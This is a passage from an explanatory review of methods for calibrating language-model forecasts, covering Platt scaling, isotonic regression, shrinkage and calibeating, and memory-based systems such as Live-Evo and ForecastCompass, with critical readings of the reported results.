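Filtering out pages that mention the outcome can introduce the opposite error. If a page's original version contained misleading evidence, a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with it, so removing the page makes the test easier than the real task was.

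A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question from the fact that it was included. This is true of resolved questions whose deadlines haven't passed, as the Queen Elizabeth case showed, and of questions written afterwards from news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such shortcuts to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset correctly.

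The safest rule is to use only questions that resolved after the model's release, since its weights can't contain information about later events. Developers now release models closer to their cutoff dates than they used to, so this rule excludes fewer usable questions than it once did. But on the day a model is released, no questions qualify yet.

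## Correcting the model's probabilities from outside

Once enough of a model's forecasts have resolved, the simplest way to use them is to correct its new probabilities without changing the model, which statisticians call recalibration. For example, if the model gives a housing bill a 70% chance of passing, a small program checks how often its earlier 70% forecasts came true and shows the user a corrected figure. The model stays stateless, and the program holds all the memory.

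### Platt scaling

One widely used correction is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for a different kind of machine learning program. Its formula is

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

When a = 0 and b = √3 (about 1.73), the formula raises a 70% forecast to 81%. A 70% forecast has odds of 7 to 3 and a logit of 0.847. Multiplying the logit by √3 gives 1.467, which converts back to 81%. The formula also changes 30% to 19% and 95% to 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

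A value of b above 1 therefore pushes forecasts away from 50%, which suits an underconfident model. An overconfident model needs a value below 1, such as b = 0.5, which turns a 90% forecast into 75%. The other number, a, moves every forecast in the same direction, which helps if the model's probabilities are generally too high or too low. With b = 1 and a = −0.5, 70% becomes 59% and 50% becomes 38%.

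The program chooses the values of a and b that would have given the best logarithmic score on past forecasts. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes this as a logistic regression, and notes that temperature scaling, another common correction, has much the same effect as Platt scaling without the parameter a.

Platt scaling can greatly improve a language model's calibration. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The AUROC, a measure of discrimination, stayed at 0.723 because Platt scaling preserves the order of the forecasts when its slope, b, is positive. The human baseline had a Brier score of 0.061, so the correction closed only a fifth of the gap between the model's score and the human one.

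The share of Claude's forecasts on the right side of 50% also rose, from 79.9% to 82.7%. A correction with a = 0 cannot move a forecast across 50%, so part of the model's error must have been a general lean towards yes or towards no.

### Binning and isotonic regression

Binning sorts past forecasts into bins, such as 75% to 85%, and replaces each new forecast with the share of events in its bin that happened. This can correct any pattern of errors, but each bin's correction depends only on the forecasts in that bin. If a record of 300 forecasts fills ten bins evenly, each bin has only 30, too few to reveal ordinary overconfidence. Platt scaling instead uses all 300 forecasts to estimate the two numbers in its formula.

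Isotonic regression is a compromise that assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. Suppose 55% of events happened at a stated 60%, 72% at a stated 70% and 66% at a stated 80%, with equal numbers of forecasts at each. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and corrects both 70% and 80% to 69%. The corrected probabilities rise in steps, and the data determine how many steps there are. The lowest and highest steps can be unreliable. If the five highest forecasts all came true, the method may correct them to 100%, which incurs an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the next such event doesn't happen.

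Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, so it needs more data. In a 2005 comparison on ordinary classification programs, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better until there were roughly a thousand cases to learn from. The choice hardly matters with plenty of data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) corrected probabilities from a source other than a language model on 4,974 questions, and the Brier score was 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which corrects the confidence of written answers, found Platt scaling consistently better than isotonic regression, binning and temperature scaling.

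### How little the program has to remember

Binning needs only two counters per bin, one for the number of forecasts and one for the number of events that happened, so ten bins take twenty whole numbers. When the housing bill fails, the program adds one to the first counter for the 70% bin and leaves the second unchanged. The program should update the counters only after the deadlines for that group of forecasts have passed, because results that arrive before then are mostly yeses.

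Once fitted, Platt scaling takes even less memory, because the program needs to store only a and b. The program can refit them from the same twenty counters by treating every forecast in a bin as equal to the bin's average, with a small loss of precision.

The counters are a summary of the full log, and the program can rebuild them whenever someone corrects an entry. They can't replace the log, because with only the counters, nobody could recheck a disputed outcome, separate bills from elections or remove the forecasts of a model no longer in use.

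### Shrinkage when there are few outcomes

Suppose 20 of a model's 80% forecasts have resolved and 12 of the events happened. Plain binning would correct the next 80% forecast to 60%. But a perfectly calibrated model would get 12 or fewer about 3% of the time, and with ten bins, at least one will fairly often show a result this unlikely by chance. So the program should lower the forecast, but not all the way to 60%.

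Shrinkage does this by adding imaginary forecasts to the real ones. If the program starts with a prior worth 40 forecasts at 80%, it counts 32 imaginary successes among them. The corrected value is

(12 + 32) / (20 + 40) = 44 / 60 = 73%

As results come in, the prior matters less. If 120 of 200 events had happened, the corrected value would be 152 / 240, or 63%.

The number 40 sets how much evidence is needed to override the model. A developer can choose it by testing several values on old forecasts and keeping the one that would have best predicted later outcomes. If there are too few old forecasts for that, the developer has to use judgment.

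Shrinkage also helps when a record covers several subjects. Fitting a separate formula to each subject leaves little data for each fit, while a single formula ignores real differences between subjects. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits a and b to all the questions, fits them again within each group, and takes a weighted average of the two pairs. The group's own pair gets a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group. That weight is 29% with 20 resolved questions, 50% with 50, and 90% with 450.

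### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several agents research each question separately. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling, with a = 0 and b = √3, to produce the final probability.

Alur and colleagues chose a value above 1 because they found that language models hedge. In one example, a model forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month. Its reasoning put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%, but it lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

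One study compared several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, applying each to the plain average of ten forecasts. Without correction, the average had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Value set in advance | Fitted to other questions in the same test | Fitted to an older set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
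| Straight-line fit | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The value set in advance, √3, came from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts. It did almost as well as a value fitted to a record of matching questions, and better than one fitted to the older questions, which were of the wrong kind. Isotonic regression lost most of its benefit when fitted to the older questions.

A fixed value takes no memory to use, but developers need outcomes to find out whether it suits their system. For the AIA Forecaster, the best value in hindsight was 2.27. Other studies have found language models overconfident, which calls for a value below 1. The difference may be partly because Alur and colleagues corrected an average. If ten agents each find different evidence for the same conclusion, the combined evidence justifies more confidence than their average forecast shows. Applying √3 to single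 forecasts from an overconfident model could make them much less accurate. If the model's 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time, the formula would raise them to 98%.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The correction barely changes forecasts near 50%, and those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve. When an event happens, raising its forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024.

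The same correction also improves people's forecasts. The best value for the superforecasters on these questions was 1.72, so comparing a corrected system with uncorrected people would unfairly favor the system. Alur and colleagues corrected both, and their system still did better over a wide range of values.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

ForecastBench's questions come from different sources, and how often the answer is yes varies widely among them. In the 400 questions that Kevin Murphy (2026) used in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the answer was yes for 88% of those about French temperatures, 33% of those about share prices and 11% of those from Polymarket. The answer was no for all 20 questions about whether a vaccine would appear for some disease.

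A single formula handles such a mixture badly. Suppose confident forecasts about share prices do so poorly that the best overall value of b is 0.5. The formula then turns a 5% forecast about a vaccine into 19%, although 5% was already too high.

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, therefore gives each source its own intercept:

logit(p′) = a + δₛ + b · logit(p)

Here δₛ is an offset for source s. In the vaccine example, an offset of about −1.5 would bring 19% back to 5%. The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, another form of shrinkage that keeps a source with few outcomes close to the common formula.

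An earlier version of the paper measured how much this component alone changes the system's score on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The full system researches each question in five independent runs and combines their forecasts. Given market prices and past frequencies, it scored 73.4 without a correction and 73.8 with either the common formula or the separate intercepts. Without that information, it scored 69.4 uncorrected and 69.3 with separate intercepts. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

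The separate intercepts helped much more when the same model answered from a single prompt, with no search. They raised its score from 59.9 to 63.4, while the common formula raised it only to 60.1. On questions generated from public data, the separate intercepts raised the score from 52.0 to 57.5. Much of the gain probably came from correcting for how often the answer is yes for each source, which a model that can search has other ways to find out.

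Putting those frequencies in the prompt did not have the same effect. With them in the prompt, the single-prompt model scored 51.9 on the data questions, and the separate intercepts still added 4.9 points. Submitting the past frequency as the forecast, without a language model, scored 58.3.

Murphy doesn't use the language model for the temperature questions, which are about whether a given day will be warmer than the day of the forecast. The program takes about 270 temperatures from the same time of year in earlier years, counts how many were above that day's temperature, adds one to the count and two to the total, and divides. This shrinks the estimate toward 50%, with a prior worth two observations. It scored 59.1, against 51.0 for the leading system from Cassi AI.

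Murphy also shrinks forecasts when separate runs disagree. For example, five runs gave 62%, 28%, 41%, 83% and 73% for whether an online atlas would start showing the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Averaging their logits gives 59%, but the system moved the forecast to 53% because the runs disagreed so much. The atlas did not make the change. Murphy fits the strength of the shrinkage to past outcomes. On 113 Metaculus questions, where runs often disagreed, shrinkage improved the Brier score from 0.180 to 0.171. On the ForecastBench questions, where runs mostly agreed, the fit gave no shrinkage.

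### What a forecaster can guarantee

A formula fitted to last year's forecasts works only if this year's are similar. Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied what a forecaster can guarantee without that assumption when they predict one event at a time and learn each outcome before predicting the next. A forecaster can't guarantee calibration without a history of past outcomes.

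In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid considered a forecaster who starts with consistent probabilities for every possible sequence of events and updates them by the rules of probability after each outcome. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain that its forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run. In general, the forecaster has to remember the whole history of outcomes.

Dawid's result concerns what the forecaster believes, which may be wrong. A forecaster who is convinced that every bill independently has a 70% chance of passing will always forecast 70%. If only 40% pass, this forecaster will treat the results as bad luck and remain certain that the frequency will eventually reach 70%.

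David Oakes showed in 1985 that no fixed rule can guarantee calibration on every sequence. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the events can prevent the event whenever the rule gives a forecast of 50% or more, and make it happen whenever the forecast is lower. The event then never happens after a forecast of 50% or more and always happens after a lower one.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way round this in 1998, which was to choose some forecasts at random. The opponent may know the method and every earlier forecast, but not the next random choice. Foster later published a simpler version. With forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, it works roughly like this:

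1. For each level from 0% to 100%, count the forecasts made and the events that happened.
2. If the frequency at some level is within five points of that level, forecast that level.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring levels where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. For example, events given 60% may have happened 72% of the time, and events given 70% only 58% of the time.
4. Choose between those two levels at random, weighting the choice by the size of their accumulated errors.

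Such a pair always exists if step 2 fails. A 0% forecast can only be too low and a 100% forecast can only be too high, so the errors must change direction somewhere between them. If the next event happens, it increases the error at 60% or reduces it at 70%, depending on which level the program chose. The weights make these effects cancel on average, whatever the opponent does, so the errors grow more slowly than the number of forecasts.

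For any sequence of events, the method guarantees that the frequency of events forecast at each level the program keeps using will almost certainly end up close to that level. Smaller steps between levels can make the match as close as desired. The program needs only the two counters per level. However, known bounds for methods of this kind improve slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many forecasts.

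Foster and Sergiu Hart (2018) removed the need for randomness by measuring calibration differently. Suppose a forecaster facing the opponent alternates between 49% and 51%, and every event given 49% happens while none given 51% does. By an ordinary tally, the forecaster is terribly calibrated. But hardly anyone treats 49% and 51% differently, and half the events happened. Their measure, smooth calibration, pools nearby forecasts with weights that fall gradually with distance, so this forecaster counts as well calibrated.

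Foster and Hart proved that a fixed rule can keep the smooth calibration error below any chosen level in the long run, even if an opponent sees each forecast before deciding the outcome. The rule needs only a fixed number of the most recent forecasts and outcomes (finite recall). A lower error level may require a longer window, but the window doesn't grow with the record. A program can therefore delete entries older than the window and keep the guarantee.

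### Calibration without skill, and calibeating

Foster and Vohra's method doesn't use the content of the questions. It could forecast bills, football matches and earthquakes in one stream and be well calibrated without any information about them, like the doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. For the same reason, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* warns that ECE can be misleadingly low for a predictor with no skill.

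A language model's forecast draws on the content of the question, and a good correction should keep that information. Foster and Hart later showed how to guarantee this with a method called "calibeating". In the simplest version, each time the model outputs 70%, the program instead forecasts the share of the model's earlier 70% forecasts that came true. This is binning, with the counts updated after every outcome.

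In the long run, on any sequence of events, the corrected forecasts will have a Brier score at least as good as the model's score minus its calibration error. The program removes the error due to miscalibration and keeps the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It needs two counters for each probability the model uses, so the model should round its forecasts to a limited set of values.

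Having to learn the right frequency at one probability level adds a total penalty of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n after n forecasts. That averages at most 0.052 per forecast after 100 forecasts and 0.0075 after 1,000. Correcting an error of ten percentage points improves the Brier score by 0.01, so the long-run guarantee ensures a net gain only after about 700 forecasts at that level. If the frequency is stable, the gain usually comes much sooner.

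These results also assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. The housing bill took eleven weeks to resolve, and an assistant could make thousands of forecasts in that time with the same uncorrected fault.

### What an outside correction can't fix

The correction changes the number but not the reasoning behind it. If the program lowers 70% to 58%, the user may get 58% with an explanation that still gives too much weight to the friendly committee chair. The model will make the same mistake about the next bill. If the model uses the 70% partway through a longer task, for example to decide whether to keep searching, the correction comes too late to affect that decision.

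The program also applies the same correction to any two 70% forecasts from the same source, even if one followed careful research and the other a misread headline. When a is 0 and b is above 1, forecasts on the wrong side of 50% get worse. With b = √3, a 40% forecast for an event that later happens drops to 33%. Alur and colleagues conclude that better evidence and reasoning remain the main ways to improve forecasts.

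Free-text answers usually go uncorrected. When an assistant writes that a bill "will probably get through", the program has no number to change. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a partial remedy, which estimates how confident an answer is, for instance from its wording, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, and rewrites the answer to match. This requires more than a small program, and estimating what "probably" meant introduces further errors.

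A fitted formula can also fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose half of a model's 70% forecasts are about sport, where 90% come true, and half are about legislative bills, where 50% do. Overall, 70% come true, so a program with one set of counters leaves the forecasts unchanged. But if a lobbyist asks only about bills, the model's 70% forecasts will come true half the time. Separate counters for each subject would reveal the problem, but each would take longer to accumulate enough results.

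Replacing the model has a similar effect. If an old model's 70% forecasts came true 81% of the time, raising them to 81% was right. But if the new model's 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, the old correction raises the avoidable part of the expected Brier penalty from 0.01 to 0.044. Discarding the old record avoids this but leaves the new model with no correction until its own forecasts resolve. As a compromise, the developer can use shrinkage, treating the old model's results as a prior equivalent to, say, 40 forecasts, so that a few hundred outcomes from the new model will outweigh them.

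## Giving the record back to the model

A developer can put the record into the model's context and let the model adjust its own probabilities, instead of correcting them from outside with a formula. A model that could read last winter's forecasts might detect that it gives friendly committee chairs too much weight, and check the calendar more carefully when the next housing bill comes up. A formula can't make that kind of correction, but it lowers a forecast every time it is supposed to, while a model may read its record and still forecast the same way.

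### A summary of past scores

The simplest version is to tell the model how well calibrated it has been. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, borrowed a game that people use to practise calibration. A model answers a series of two-choice questions, gives each answer a confidence from 50% to 99%, and wins or loses points. After every answer, the software reports the model's running accuracy, average confidence and a verdict, such as "You are currently overconfident." It then puts this history into the model's context for a separate test, either TriviaQA or MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

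Fang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024. Every model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell after the game on both TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 70B did best on TriviaQA, where its ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.089 and its Brier score improved from 0.180 to 0.152. On MMLU-Pro, its ECE fell from 0.599 to 0.532, which still left it very overconfident.

Accuracy fell by one to four percentage points in six of the eight combinations of model and test. Some answers must therefore have changed, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as rescaling confidence without changing the answers.

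The models probably did not learn much from the record itself. In Fang and colleagues' example history, one right answer at 80% confidence leads to the verdict "underconfident", and one wrong answer two questions later reverses it. Yet for the two smaller models, a five-question game gave at least half the ECE improvement of a fifty-question game, and in one case slightly more improvement than the longer game.

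The results under two scoring rules also suggest that the models were responding to the verdict and not working out how to earn points. In one version of the game, a right answer earns as many points as a wrong one loses, 49 at 70% confidence and 99 at 99%. A model with a 70% chance of being right would average 19.6 points by saying 70% and 39.6 by saying 99%, so this rule rewards exaggeration. The other version takes away 74 points for a wrong answer at 70% and 564 at 99%, so the same model would do best by saying 70%. ECE fell under both rules, and only somewhat more under the second.

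A fixed correction to the model's confidence ratings might have done as well or better. Llama 3.1 70B got 80% of the TriviaQA questions right, so if it was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.176 implies an average confidence of about 98%. Subtracting 18 points from every rating would have brought average confidence in line with accuracy without changing the answers. Fang and colleagues compared their game with asking the model to check its own work, which barely helped, but not with a fixed correction.

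### Successes and failures in sequence

A model could also read the individual results and draw its own conclusions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for failing code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts stayed in the context, along with the model's code and the result.

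Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all the models could solve or that none could. They built 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the tasks at each position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that could tell the tasks apart perfectly would earn 50 cents a contract.

Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with an average stated chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

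The profitable models hadn't become much better at telling which tasks they could solve. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2

Accepting every task earns nothing, while accepting 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. A model that can already partly tell the tasks apart can earn more just by accepting fewer of them, and this is mostly what happened. Stone and Opel's art students had learned something similar when they shifted all their estimates towards the middle.

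The shortness of the record partly excuses the models. Someone who succeeds 80% of the time will still get four or fewer out of eight right about 6% of the time. A sensible forecaster who started at 80% would therefore lower the estimate after four failures in eight, but not all the way to 50%. The record was often shorter than eight results because the model got no results for contracts it declined, so nothing in the record could reveal that a model had become too cautious. An assistant would have the same problem if its log included only the forecasts that somebody acted on.

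The prompt also helped by stating that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". This was not sufficient, since all the models received the same sentence and GPT-4.1 hardly responded. But the experiment can't show how the Claude models would have responded to the results without it. Barkan and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a model that could reason might have solved the task before estimating its chances. Newer models with reasoning may make better use of the same history.

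Telling a model whether its answers were right can even make its confidence less informative. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six openly available models a series of word pairs. For each pair, the model either copied the second word or made one up. Later in the same conversation, it had to identify which words it had made up and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the runs, it received feedback after each answer on whether it had been right.

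Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the words they had copied and 38% of the words they had made up. With feedback, both figures were about 57%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of word was 57% either way, so feedback changed which mistakes the models made but not how many.

The effects varied a lot between models. Llama 3.3 70B became better at telling the two kinds of word apart, but its confidence ratings became misleading. With ten words to judge, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was partly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word, since its ratings became more informative among the copied words. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B systematically gave the wrong answer.

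This task is very different from forecasting, and the models are fairly small. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a bare mark helps little because it doesn't explain why an answer was wrong. Their results without feedback also suggest that a model may not reliably recognise a word it wrote a few turns earlier, so the software should label each old forecast with its author.

### A history without outcomes

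A model's own history seems to do little for its calibration if it doesn't include outcomes, and may even harm it. Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues, which measured people's and models' confidence before and after they answered trivia questions and interpreted drawings. Many of the models were more overconfident afterwards. Barkan and colleagues found something similar when they asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software repair tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

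The belief notebook in *Forecast-Dojo* is also a history without outcomes. With the notebook, the Brier score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best forecaster in that study, improved from 0.554 to 0.546. But the notebook also cut the model's unusable answers from 4.5% to 0.5%, and Ye and colleagues count an unusable answer as an equal probability for every option. On forecasts that were usable both with and without the notebook, the score was slightly better without it, by 0.001.

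The cost savings were clearer. GPT-5.5 cost $3.90 per forecast with the notebook and $5.85 without it. The notebook saved the most when little had happened since the last forecast.

### Live-Evo

Most recent work gives the model written lessons drawn from resolved forecasts. A lesson can say what to look for as well as which way to move a number. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, describe a system that keeps a store of such lessons and gives each one a weight, starting at 1. It handles a new question like this:

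1. The model writes a few search queries. The software ranks the stored lessons by their similarity to the queries multiplied by their weights, and takes up to five.
2. The model turns these lessons into three to five points of advice for the question. A separate note tells it how to use lessons, for example by not applying advice about sport to politics.
3. The model forecasts twice, once with the advice and once without.
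4. When the outcome is known, the software subtracts the Brier score with the advice from the score without it, and adds the difference to the weight of every lesson used.
5. If the advice did not help, the model writes a new note on how to use lessons.
6. The model writes new lessons from the worst 30% of its forecasts. The software reruns each of those questions with the new lesson and stores the lesson only if the Brier score improves by at least 0.05.

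Forecasting everything twice is expensive, but it gives Live-Evo something that most memory systems lack, a direct measurement of whether the memory helped.

The measurement is very noisy for any one lesson. In a worked example, the model forecasts an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, which Cincinnati won. The model gives Cincinnati a 35% chance without advice and 55% with it. Zhang and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.53 and 0.25, so this one game raises the lessons' weights by 0.28. (The stated probabilities would give 0.42 and 0.20.) A lesson that makes forecasts worse on average could easily gain weight this way.

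The same example may also involve leakage. The last search is meant to find season statistics, but its results "confirm the game conclusion", and the model's reasoning refers to a 33–31 victory, apparently the final score. If so, the lessons gained weight for a forecast the model made with the answer in its context.

Step 6 adds hindsight to the store even when nothing leaks. Suppose a calibrated model gives ten bills a 70% chance of passing and seven pass. Its forecasts were sound, but the worst 30% are those for the three bills that failed, so every new lesson will be about why 70% was too high. The software tests each lesson on a bill that failed, so a lesson that simply makes the model more pessimistic will pass the test. Step 4 offers some protection, because a pessimistic lesson will lose weight when later bills pass, but by then it will already have affected some forecasts.

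Zhang and colleagues tested Live-Evo over ten weeks on 500 questions from Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets. They also tested it on FutureX, a benchmark that adds new questions every week. The last column shows the reported improvement in the Brier score.

| Benchmark | Model | Without memory | With memory | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.14 | 20.8% |
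| Prophet Arena | GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 3.0% |
| Prophet Arena | GPT-5-mini | 0.16 | 0.15 | 4.5% |
| Prophet Arena | Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3.5% |
| FutureX | GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.31 | 4.4% |
| FutureX | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.1% |
| FutureX | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.3% |
| FutureX | GPT-5.6-luna | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.3% |

The first row is the headline result, and no other row shows a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to weaker models having more room to improve and more mistakes to learn from. But Qwen3-8B started from the same score and improved by only 3.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini itself got slightly worse on FutureX. The tables give no confidence intervals, so gains of a few per cent could be chance.

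The memory doesn't clearly become more useful as it grows. With GPT-4.1-mini on Prophet Arena, the largest gains came in the second, fifth, sixth and eighth weeks. There was no gain in the ninth week and a gain of 0.01 in the tenth. A simpler system called ReMem, which stores summaries of past attempts and retrieves the relevant ones, scored 0.16, closer to Live-Evo's score than to the score without memory.

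Better research mattered more than memory on FutureX. Live-Evo with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31, while two research systems without a store of lessons scored 0.23 and 0.25 (lower is better). But Live-Evo narrowed the gap in the second five weeks and did slightly better than the weaker of the two.

### ForecastCompass

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) organises lessons by subject instead of storing them one by one. Each subject, such as whether a commodity will reach a given price by a given date, has its own memory with two parts. The first lists factors to investigate, such as refinery outages and stock levels for fuel prices, and notes how each usually affects the forecast. The second contains advice on probabilities, such as avoiding near-certainty based on a single source.

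The system updates its memory every week:

1. The model assigns each resolved question to a subject, or creates a new subject if none fits.
2. It answers the question again, this time with no date limit on its searches.
3. It compares the two attempts with the actual outcome and suggests changes to the memory.
4. It looks for suggestions that recur in at least two questions and drops the rest.
5. It rewrites the memory for the subject, then goes back to step 3 for another pass over the same questions.

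Step 4 is a sensible way to avoid learning too much from one surprise, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because two questions in the same week may share a cause.

Chang and colleagues compared the full system with the plain model and with a version that built a memory from one initial week of questions and never updated it. The table shows average Brier scores over four weeks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Initial memory only | Weekly updates |
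|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

These gains are much larger than most of Live-Evo's and have better statistical support. Chang and colleagues give the size of their tests in weeks, not questions, but they do report confidence intervals. For GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, the memory improved the score by 0.076, with a 95% interval from 0.056 to 0.092. On FutureX it improved the score by 0.026, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.044. That interval only just excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of less than 0.001. Six further weeks of FutureX are more reassuring, because the memory improved the score in every one of them, from 0.227 to 0.196 on average.

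Most of the gain on Prophet Arena came from the initial memory. With GPT-5-mini, it accounted for 0.067 of the 0.075 improvement, and three weeks of further outcomes added the other 0.008. On FutureX the updates contributed more, up to about half of the gain with Gemini. A single week of results provides little evidence for learning calibration, so the initial memory may work mainly as a well-written set of instructions. For example, one of its rules for sports matches is to start from the betting market's probability, after removing the bookmaker's margin. A person could have put this good advice in the prompt without any record.

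The memory also seems to do more than correct confidence. GPT-5-mini's ECE on Prophet Arena fell from 0.114 to 0.077. A uniform gap of 11 points between confidence and frequency adds only about 0.013 to an ordinary Brier score, or 0.026 in the version used here, which sums the errors over all outcomes. Even perfect calibration would probably not have produced the 0.075 improvement in Brier score, so most of it must have come from better evidence or better reasoning.

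A less welcome explanation is that the memory helped the model find leaked answers. In step 2, with no date limit, GPT-5-mini scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena, while ForecastCompass scored 0.075. A model that can look up results should score close to zero, and should certainly beat one that can't. Chang and colleagues attribute the worse score to hindsight making the unrestricted model overconfident. The plain model may also have been bad at finding or trusting published results, and the memory may have made it better. One lesson about sports matches is to work out whether a question is still open or "should collapse toward a recorded outcome", which is useless advice for a forecaster who cannot see the outcome.

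Chang and colleagues took precautions against this. They limited searches to information from at least a week before each question resolved, and their instructions forbid storing outcomes, names of people or teams, and exact dates. The sports memory also contains a warning against using evidence from after the cutoff. But date limits on searches are known to let later information through, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain on questions that had not yet resolved.

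The method is also sensitive to the number of passes in step 5. Chang and colleagues chose three passes for Prophet Arena and two for FutureX because those numbers did best in the first test week, so that week is not an independent test. With a single pass, GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena that week would have been 0.135, slightly worse than the 0.130 it got with no memory. In a later experiment on FutureX, they held back a fifth of one week's questions to choose the number of passes, and one pass did best on those questions. In the following week, however, only two passes improved on the 0.225 that the model scored without a memory. Two passes scored 0.209, three scored 0.232 and one scored 0.240.

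Retrieving old forecasts without first turning them into lessons was less reliable. Chang and colleagues adapted a system called A-Mem to fetch similar past questions, along with the model's reasoning, its probabilities and the outcomes. This significantly improved GPT-5-mini's average score on Prophet Arena, from 0.150 to 0.109 (lower is better), but did not help Gemini. Reflexion, which stores a written reflection on each past forecast, left GPT-5-mini's score at 0.150.

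One model can apparently use lessons written by another. In the appendix, GPT-5-mini forecast better on FutureX with a memory that Gemini had written than with none. (One passage in the main text gives the opposite direction of transfer.) This helps a developer who replaces a model, but it also suggests that the memory holds general forecasting advice more than a record of one model's faults.

### A system in continuous use

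The largest published example of feedback in use is a system of seven forecasting agents, each covering a field such as energy, biotechnology or financial markets. Vyborov, who built it with Dmytro Filatov, reports that it logged 96,161 predictions between February and July 2026, and that 73,552 of them had resolved. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

A separate agent scores the forecasts and sends each forecaster advice, for example that it is underconfident. When a forecast misses by more than 0.40, another agent writes a lesson about the assumption that failed. One lesson is that oil producers can change output faster than the forecaster had assumed. All seven forecasters search these lessons before making new predictions.

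The system also extracts the assumptions behind each forecast and tracks how often forecasts that relied on them succeeded. Of its 56,347 assumptions, those rated "strong" have a success rate of 75%, compared with 59% for those rated "fading". The system assigns these ratings from recent success rates, so some difference was inevitable, although Vyborov presents it as validation. A better test would check whether the ratings predict the success of later forecasts.

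Of the five agents with enough data to compare before and after the advice began, three improved on both their Brier scores and their "surprise rates", with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The clearest case is the biotechnology agent, which raised its average confidence by 7.7 points after repeated messages that it was about 11 points underconfident, and its Brier score improved. The agents for markets and semiconductors also received advice to raise their confidence but lowered it, and their surprise rates rose.

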